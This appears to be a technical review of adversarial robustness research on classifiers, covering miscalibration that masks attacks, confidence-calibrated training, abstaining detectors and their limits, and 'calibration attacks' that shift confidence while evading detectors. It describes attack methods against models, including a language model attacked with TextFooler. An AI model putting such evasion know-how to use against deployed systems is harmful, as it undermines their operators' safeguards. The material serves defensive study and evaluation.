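Higher confidence alone can make a model appear more robust. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) took a language model that classifies film reviews and multiplied its logits by a large constant. This changed none of its answers on clean text, so clean accuracy stayed at 88.96%. Accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words, rose from 17.8% to 54.4%.

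TextFooler, unlike FGSM, searches for damaging word substitutions by measuring how each one changes the output. When nearly every output has a confidence of 99.9% or more, the differences are too small to guide the search. Very low confidence can have the same effect. Raina and colleagues also scaled the logits down until the average confidence was 50.00007%, and accuracy under an attack that alters individual characters rose from 20.1% to 32.2%.

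Researchers found by accident that an adversarial training method that had worked well on images made their text models almost 100% confident. They traced this to gradient normalisation, a step that rescales the gradients during training. Adding the same step to other training methods also produced extreme confidence. A likely reason is that gradients normally shrink as the network becomes more confident, which slows the growth of the logits, whereas rescaled gradients stay large enough to keep the logits growing.

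| Training | Confidence on clean text | Accuracy under TextFooler | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.1% | 17.8% | – |
| Ordinary, logits scaled up afterwards | 99.98% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary, gradient normalisation | 99.96% | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| PGD, gradient normalisation | 99.96% | 58.0% | 17.7% |

PGD training without the normalisation scored 19.9%. Comparing only the 58.0% with the 17.8% would make adversarial training appear to add 40 points.

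### A test for apparent robustness

Raina and colleagues' recalibration can serve as a general test:

1. Make a copy of the defended model and divide its logits by a temperature T, fitted on clean validation data as in ordinary temperature scaling.
2. Run the attack on the copy.
3. Give the resulting inputs to the original, unscaled model and measure its accuracy.

If changing a model's temperature lowers its accuracy under attack to that of an undefended model, extremely high or low confidence caused the apparent robustness. A fitted temperature was enough to show this for the overconfident models. For the underconfident one, Raina and colleagues had to search for the temperature at which the attack did the most damage.

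A gain that remains under the test does not come from the scale of the outputs, but it may come from another kind of masking. The CIFAR-10 network with label smoothing would probably pass, since an attack on its logit margin also failed, and rescaling does not affect that attack. Evaluations therefore need to combine the test with transferred attacks, varied starting points and AutoAttack.

Some gains survive recalibration. Raina and colleagues trained the film-review model at T = 200, without distillation. After recalibration, its accuracy under TextFooler was 26.8%, compared with 18.8% for the same training at T = 1, and clean accuracy fell by one point. Unlike rescaling a finished network, training at a high temperature changes what the network learns. This difference might help explain why dividing a distilled network's logits didn't restore FGSM's effectiveness, though nobody seems to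 have tested this.

### Label smoothing with adversarial training

Label smoothing may be more useful as an addition to adversarial training than as a replacement for it. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes softer labels as an established way to improve adversarial training and reduce its overfitting, but says there is still no unified explanation for these benefits. In many versions of this method, the softer labels come from a second network, as in distillation.

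The best single-step methods in Pan and Yao's benchmark combine strong smoothing with real robustness. However, every method in the benchmark used strong smoothing, so the results can't show how much it contributes to robustness.

The effect of label smoothing seems to depend on how it is distributed across classes. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) first used a smoothing strength of 0.2 for every CIFAR-10 class during adversarial training, then used 0.05 for the hard classes and 0.35 for the easy ones. Accuracy under PGD improved for the two hardest classes, from 24.2% and 30.9%, and the average rose slightly. Because the test used only PGD, masking could account for part of the change.

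*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) varied label smoothing by image in networks trained on PGD examples. Smoothing the labels of hard examples raised robust accuracy, while smoothing those of normal examples lowered it. Removing the hard examples from training raised robust accuracy by a similar amount. The benefit therefore seems to come from fitting the hard examples less closely rather than from softer outputs in general.

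## Declining to answer when confidence is low

Label smoothing makes a network less confident on every picture. Another approach is to make it unsure only on attacked pictures and let the system decline to answer when confidence is below a threshold. The defence then fails only when the network gives a wrong answer with confidence above the threshold. This approach is better suited to a system that can hand doubtful cases to a person than to one that has to act at once.

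### Counting errors when the system can decline

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, set the confidence threshold τ so that the system still answers 99% of the clean pictures that the network classifies correctly. If a network gets 900 of 1,000 held-out pictures right, τ is just high enough to reject the nine least confident of those 900 answers. They don't use attacked pictures to choose τ, so the rule limits how many right answers the system rejects but not how many wrong ones it accepts.

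Robust error also needs a new definition. For a given budget it becomes

robust error = A / B

- A is the number of pictures for which some allowed change produces a wrong answer with confidence of at least τ.
- B is the number of pictures for which some allowed change produces any answer with confidence of at least τ.

An unchanged picture counts as an allowed version of itself, so B includes nearly every picture. Suppose an attacker can get a confident wrong answer on 300 of 1,000 pictures, and confidence is below the threshold for every allowed version of 20 others. The robust error is then 300/980, or 30.6%. With τ = 0, the system answers everything, and the formula gives the ordinary robust error.

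This measure of robust error counts declining to answer as a success. A network that classifies every clean picture correctly and declines every attacked one has a robust error of zero, even though an attacker can stop it from answering at all.

### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

The method changes two parts of ordinary adversarial training, the attack and the label. Half of each batch is clean and keeps its normal labels. The other half goes through these steps:

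1. Search within the budget for the change δ that gives the highest probability to any single wrong class. (An ordinary attack lowers the probability of the right class, which may leave the rest spread over several wrong classes, none of them above the threshold.)
2. Compute λ = (1 − maxᵢ |δᵢ| / ε)^ρ, with ρ = 10. This is 1 for an unchanged picture and 0 for one that uses the full budget.
3. Build the target by giving the right class a share λ and spreading the remaining 1 − λ evenly over all K classes.
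4. Update the weights to lower the cross-entropy on both halves.

With ten classes, the target fades quickly:

| Largest change, as a share of the budget | Target for the right class |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 41.4% |
| 20% | 19.7% |
| 50% | 10.1% |
| 100% | 10% |

The hope is that this uncertainty continues beyond the training budget. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give confident, correct answers everywhere within the budget. Those answers can't continue indefinitely beyond it, because other classes lie further out, but equal probabilities for all classes can continue in any direction. When Stutz and colleagues gradually blended an MNIST 2 into a 7, their network's confidence soon dropped and stayed low for most of the way, while an adversarially trained network remained highly confident throughout.

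The network was trained on 40-step attacks, so the results don't show how the method would work with FGSM. A plain FGSM step moves nearly every pixel by the full ε, which makes λ zero every time. Training would then never include intermediate values of λ, and the network might learn to lower its confidence only for full-sized steps.

### An example with two inputs

Stutz and colleagues also prove that on some problems ordinary adversarial training must make mistakes that their method can avoid. In one such problem, there are two inputs exactly ε apart. One is from class A and makes up 70% of the data, and the other is from class B and makes up the remaining 30%. An attacker can turn either input into the other.

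In ordinary adversarial training, the training data then has both labels at both places. The model does best by answering "A" with 70% confidence everywhere, so it gets every B wrong and has a clean error of 30%. Making half of each batch clean doesn't help.

In confidence-calibrated training, an attacked input that has moved the full distance counts half towards each class. For every 100 clean inputs and their 100 attacked versions, the totals are:

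| Place | Weight for A | Weight for B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 70 + 15 = 85 | 15 | A, 85% |
| Input B | 35 | 30 + 35 = 65 | B, 65% |

Both clean inputs now get the right answer. The same holds for other class proportions as long as λ at distance ε is smaller than the ratio of the rarer class to the more common one. The λ above always meets this condition because it is zero at distance ε.

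The proof covers only clean error. An attacker who moves A onto B still gets the answer "B" with 65% confidence, and no threshold can reject that input without also rejecting the genuine B. The example is also very different from CIFAR-10, where Yang and colleagues found that the closest training pictures from different classes are 0.212 apart, about seven times the budget used here. If the method keeps more clean accuracy on such data, it is more likely because the network never has to classify strongly attacked pictures correctly, so it can keep using patterns that a small change would reverse.

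### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

The table gives error rates for networks of the same design. "50/50" is ordinary adversarial training with half of each batch attacked, and "calibrated" is the new method. In every row but the first, the network may decline to answer under the 99% rule. The attacked rows combine up to seven kinds of attack with many restarts, and a picture counts as an error if any attempt succeeds.

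| | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, 50/50 | CIFAR-10, calibrated | SVHN, 50/50 | SVHN, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no threshold | 8.3% | 16.6% | 10.1% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Clean, with threshold | 7.4% | 15.5% | 6.7% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| Maximum norm, ε = 0.03 (used in training) | 100% | 62.7% | 68.4% | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| Maximum norm, ε = 0.06 | 100% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| L2 norm, ε = 2 | 100% | 98.4% | 52.2% | 99.4% | 29.0% |
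| Any change to a three-pixel border | 96.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% | 33.6% | 3.7% |

By these figures, the threshold removed more than a third of the calibrated network's mistakes on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, but only about a tenth of the 50/50 network's.

Against the attack used in training, the method did better than 50/50 training on SVHN but worse on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, an attacker could still get a confident wrong answer on more than two thirds of the images. A larger network trained with TRADES had a robust error of 43.5% in the same test.

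The largest gains are against attacks that the networks had not seen in training, but the reported L2 errors are too low. A change of 0.03 to each of the 3,072 values in a picture has an L2 length of at most 0.03 × √3,072 = 1.66. Every attack in the ε = 0.03 row is therefore also allowed under an L2 budget of 2, so the true L2 error can't be much lower than the error in that row. Allowing for the few pictures that the system declines even without an attack, it must be at least about 65% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on SVHN. These minimums are still well below the 98.4% and 99.4% for 50/50 training, but the L2 attacks clearly missed many changes that cause errors.

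Other results also suggest that the attacks worked poorly on the calibrated network. On SVHN, the best single attack run produced an error of 23.6%, compared with 39.1% for all 84 runs together, while the figures for the 50/50 network were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues take the larger gap as a sign that their calibrated network is harder to break, but it also means that further attacks would probably raise its error more. The network's nearly flat outputs may be masking the gradients.

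When attackers started from random noise and raised the confidence, however, the calibrated CIFAR-10 network accepted none of the resulting images, while the 50/50 network accepted 75%.

### Networks that respond only near their training data

Another way to make a network unsure is to change its units. The finite Gaussian neuron multiplies an ordinary unit's output by a factor that shrinks with distance from a centre c:

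output = φ( Σ wᵢxᵢ ) · exp( −Σ (xᵢ − cᵢ)² / σ² )

Here φ is the usual activation function and σ sets the width of the region in which the unit responds. Training adds a penalty on σ², so the regions shrink until they just cover the data. In deeper layers, the factor is also multiplied by the largest factor from the previous layer, so if an input makes every unit in one layer output zero, the next layer outputs zero too. When all ten outputs are zero, the softmax gives every class 10%, and any threshold above 10% rejects the answer.

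These units resemble RBF units, but engineers can convert an existing network to them by keeping its weights and starting with a very large σ. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* tests three converted MNIST networks, all with more than 97% accuracy on validation digits. It counts an FGSM attack as successful if the network gives a wrong answer with more than 50% confidence. The network with no retraining and the one retrained for a single epoch were about as vulnerable to small steps as the original, and were safe only from larger ones. The third was retrained for 100 epochs with a much stronger penalty on σ², and no attack on it succeeded at any ε, even one grey level out of 255.

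That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because in the example plotted the network also declined to answer after tiny, harmless random changes. Yet it accepts new digits that differ far more from its training data, and it keeps answering as one digit is blended linearly into another. The dissertation does not explain this difference. One possible explanation is that MNIST digits have a perfectly black background, which blending two digits preserves and both FGSM and random noise destroy. If so, the defence relies on a peculiarity of MNIST.

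A Bayesian network, which learns a probability distribution for each weight and combines many samples, did the opposite. It classified slightly altered digits correctly, and no attack succeeded until the change exceeded about 1/32 of the pixel range. But it often gave confident answers on heavily altered digits. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the attacks on it came from an ordinary network.

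The tests with stronger attacks used recordings of spoken words. PGD fooled the finite Gaussian networks about as reliably as an ordinary network. Most of them did better than the original against a Carlini–Wagner attack, but a converted network retrained for 21 epochs did not, so longer retraining doesn't reliably help.

### Attackers who aim for high confidence

An attacker who knows about the threshold in any of these defences will try to pass it. Earlier detectors performed badly for this reason. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten detection methods and concluded that the properties these methods tested for were not intrinsic to adversarial examples. Many of the methods failed even when the attacker knew nothing about them.

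Confidence-calibrated training addresses this by training on attacks that maximise confidence in a wrong class. Stutz and colleagues compared it with two detectors that inspect a network's internal features. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, the detectors had robust errors of 99.0% and 94.1%, although the attacks did not target them specifically. The calibrated network's robust error was lower, at 68.4%, but still too high to solve the problem.

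### Detecting attacks and classifying them

A deeper objection is that recognising attacks may not be much easier than classifying them correctly. A "detector" here is any classifier that may decline to answer, and it is robust at distance ε on a picture if it classifies the clean version correctly and gives no wrong answer on any altered version within that distance. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that such a detector can be turned into a classifier that never declines and is robust at ε/2.

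The classifier handles an attacked picture x̂ as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it answers, use that answer.
2. If it declines, search within ε/2 of x̂ for a picture on which it does answer, and use the answer to that picture.

The search always succeeds on pictures where the detector is robust, because the clean original is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector answers it. Any picture the search finds is also within ε/2 of x̂, so it is within ε of the original. The detector never gives a wrong answer within that distance, so the result is correct.

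Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector declines whenever the classifier gives a different answer for some picture within ε/2 of the input. If an attacked picture is within ε of the original, a point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both. The classifier answers correctly at that point, so the detector either gives the same correct answer or declines. The detector loses accuracy on ordinary pictures, and its clean accuracy may be no higher than the classifier's robust accuracy.

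Both constructions are far too slow to use, because they search every picture within a given distance. Tramèr uses them to check whether published results are plausible. One CIFAR-10 detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75% at an L2 distance of 2.9. This implies a slow classifier with the same accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Of 14 published detectors, 12, including the feature-squeezing detector on ImageNet, implied classifiers better than any known at the time. Most had been tested only against fixed attacks.

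Tramèr grants that nobody knows whether slow classifiers can be more robust than fast ones, which leaves defenders a possible reply. But he argues that robust classifiers seem to be limited by data rather than computing time, and the construction needs no extra data. Results with mathematical guarantees also fit the theorem. A certified CIFAR-10 classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a separately developed certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

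Confidence-calibrated training passes this check on CIFAR-10. Its robust error of 68.4% leaves at most about 32% of pictures safe at a distance of 0.03, which implies a classifier with about 32% accuracy at half that distance. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 79% accuracy at 4/255 (about 0.016). The defence's MNIST result is more surprising. A robust error of 0.3% at an L2 distance of 3 implies a classifier with more than 99% accuracy at 1.5, while the best in the comparison had 72% at 2.1. The distances differ, so this gap is only a reason to test the defence again.

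Declining to answer is still useful under the theorem, because it can double the size of the perturbation a system withstands. But a detector that appears to do much better than that has probably not been tested against a strong enough attack.

### Attacks that change only the confidence

An attacker doesn't have to change the answer to harm a system that relies on confidence. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, studied attacks that keep the network's answer, right or wrong, and move only its confidence. They based one set on Square Attack. These are the results for a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100:

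| Attack | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 5.2% |
| Lower all confidences | 46.5% | 54.0% |
| Raise all confidences | 99.6% | 12.4% |
| Lower them on right answers, raise them on wrong ones | 50.2% | 60.6% |
| Move each towards a random value | 51.4% | 55.8% |

Raising confidence on every picture changes the ECE little because most of the answers are right, but it makes a system with a confidence threshold accept more wrong answers. Lowering confidence makes the system decline pictures it would have classified correctly. The combined attack has both effects. In principle, it can give right answers the lowest possible confidence, 1/K, and wrong answers 100%, which raises the ECE to 1 − q/K, where q is the accuracy and K is the number of classes.

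Anyone who monitors only accuracy will miss these attacks, and existing detectors often miss them too. On CIFAR-100, one detector separated ordinary Square Attack images from clean ones perfectly, with an area under the curve of 1.00. This fell to 0.71 when the attack lowered confidence and to 0.52, almost chance level, when the attack raised confidence.

Temperature scaling barely helped. With it, the ResNet-50's ECE rose from 3.4% before the combined attack to 64.3% after it. Obadinma and colleagues designed the best defence overall, which raises low confidences into a narrower, higher range. It reduced the ECE after the attack to 21.8%. This works because most answers are right, so high confidence is usually justified. If the adjustment keeps the confidences in the same order, as its formula suggests, it can't help a threshold separate right answers from wrong ones.

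Adversarial training seems to limit how far an attacker can shift a network's confidence. Three CIFAR-100 networks from RobustBench, trained against multi-step attacks, had an ECE of 14% to 19% before the combined attack and 21% to 25% after it. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) saw a similar pattern on ImageNet with ε = 2/255 in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*. Their strongest attack of this kind raised calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and from 9.0% to 13.5% for an adversarially trained one. In both studies, the robust networks were worse calibrated than ordinary ones before the attack.

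### Guarantees for calibration under attack

Because stronger attacks keep overturning test results, some researchers look for mathematical limits on how bad calibration can get. Emde and colleagues start from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and combines the answers. For each picture, existing theory then gives an L2 radius within which the answer can't change, and a lowest and highest possible confidence, l and u. (These guarantees hold with high probability, because they rest on a finite number of noisy copies.)

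The simplest result concerns a version of the Brier score that uses only the confidence of the chosen class. Since the attacker can't change the answers, the worst case is the lowest confidence on every right answer and the highest on every wrong one:

worst Brier score = (1/N) · [ Σ over right answers (1 − l)² + Σ over wrong answers u² ]

A right answer with a confidence range of 70% to 95% contributes 0.09 to the sum, and a wrong one with a range of 40% to 65% contributes 0.42. The same ranges would be useful to a system that declines to answer when its confidence is low. If the upper end of a wrong answer's range, u, is below the system's threshold, no attack within the radius can get that answer accepted.

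The worst ECE is harder to find because it depends on which bin each confidence falls into. Emde and colleagues search for it numerically, but the search may miss the true maximum, so its result is an estimate and not a firm upper limit.

On CIFAR-10, the estimated worst-case expected calibration error for adversarially trained smoothed networks was 10.9% at a radius of 0.05 and 49.3% at 0.5. Further training on attacks that target calibration lowered the error at 0.5 to 41.3% but hardly changed it at 0.05. These figures cover only images whose answers can't change within the radius. At 0.5, the networks had certifiably correct answers on fewer than 60% of the test images. Even a radius of 0.5 is small by the standards of FGSM. A step of that L2 length that changes all 3,072 values by the same amount moves each by about 2.3/255, compared with the usual 8/255.

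Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, avoid smoothing and retraining. Their method takes any trained classifier and limits the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin:

gap under attack ≤ gap on clean pictures + √( ln(2/α) / 2m ) + L · R

Here m is the number of pictures in the bin, α is 0.05, R is the L2 radius, and L is the steepest slope of the confidence at any of those pictures. The middle term allows for chance and is about 10 percentage points when the bin has 200 pictures. The formula applies only to pictures whose confidence is far enough from the edges of its bin to stay inside it.

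The limit was tested on 11 sets of medical images with R = 0.1. On the eight sets whose test images resembled the validation images, the measured gap stayed below the limit in 90% to 99% of bins. For the smallest transformer network under FGSM, it did so in about 91% of bins, and the limit and the measured gap differed by 34 points on average. When the test images differed from the validation images, the gap exceeded the limit much more often. For a ResNet-18 under FGSM, it stayed below the limit in only 27% of bins.

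The method fails in one bin out of ten, so it does not give a true guarantee. One reason is that it measures the slope only at the clean picture. It therefore relies on the same linear approximation as FGSM, and the confidence may change faster a short distance away. The term for chance accounts for which pictures happen to be in the sample, but not for an attack that lowers accuracy by changing the answers. Fillioux and colleagues say that their method guarantees nothing about accuracy under attack. The radius is also tiny. Each picture has at least 784 pixel values, ranging from 0 to 1, so an FGSM step of L2 length 0.1 changes each value by less than one grey level.
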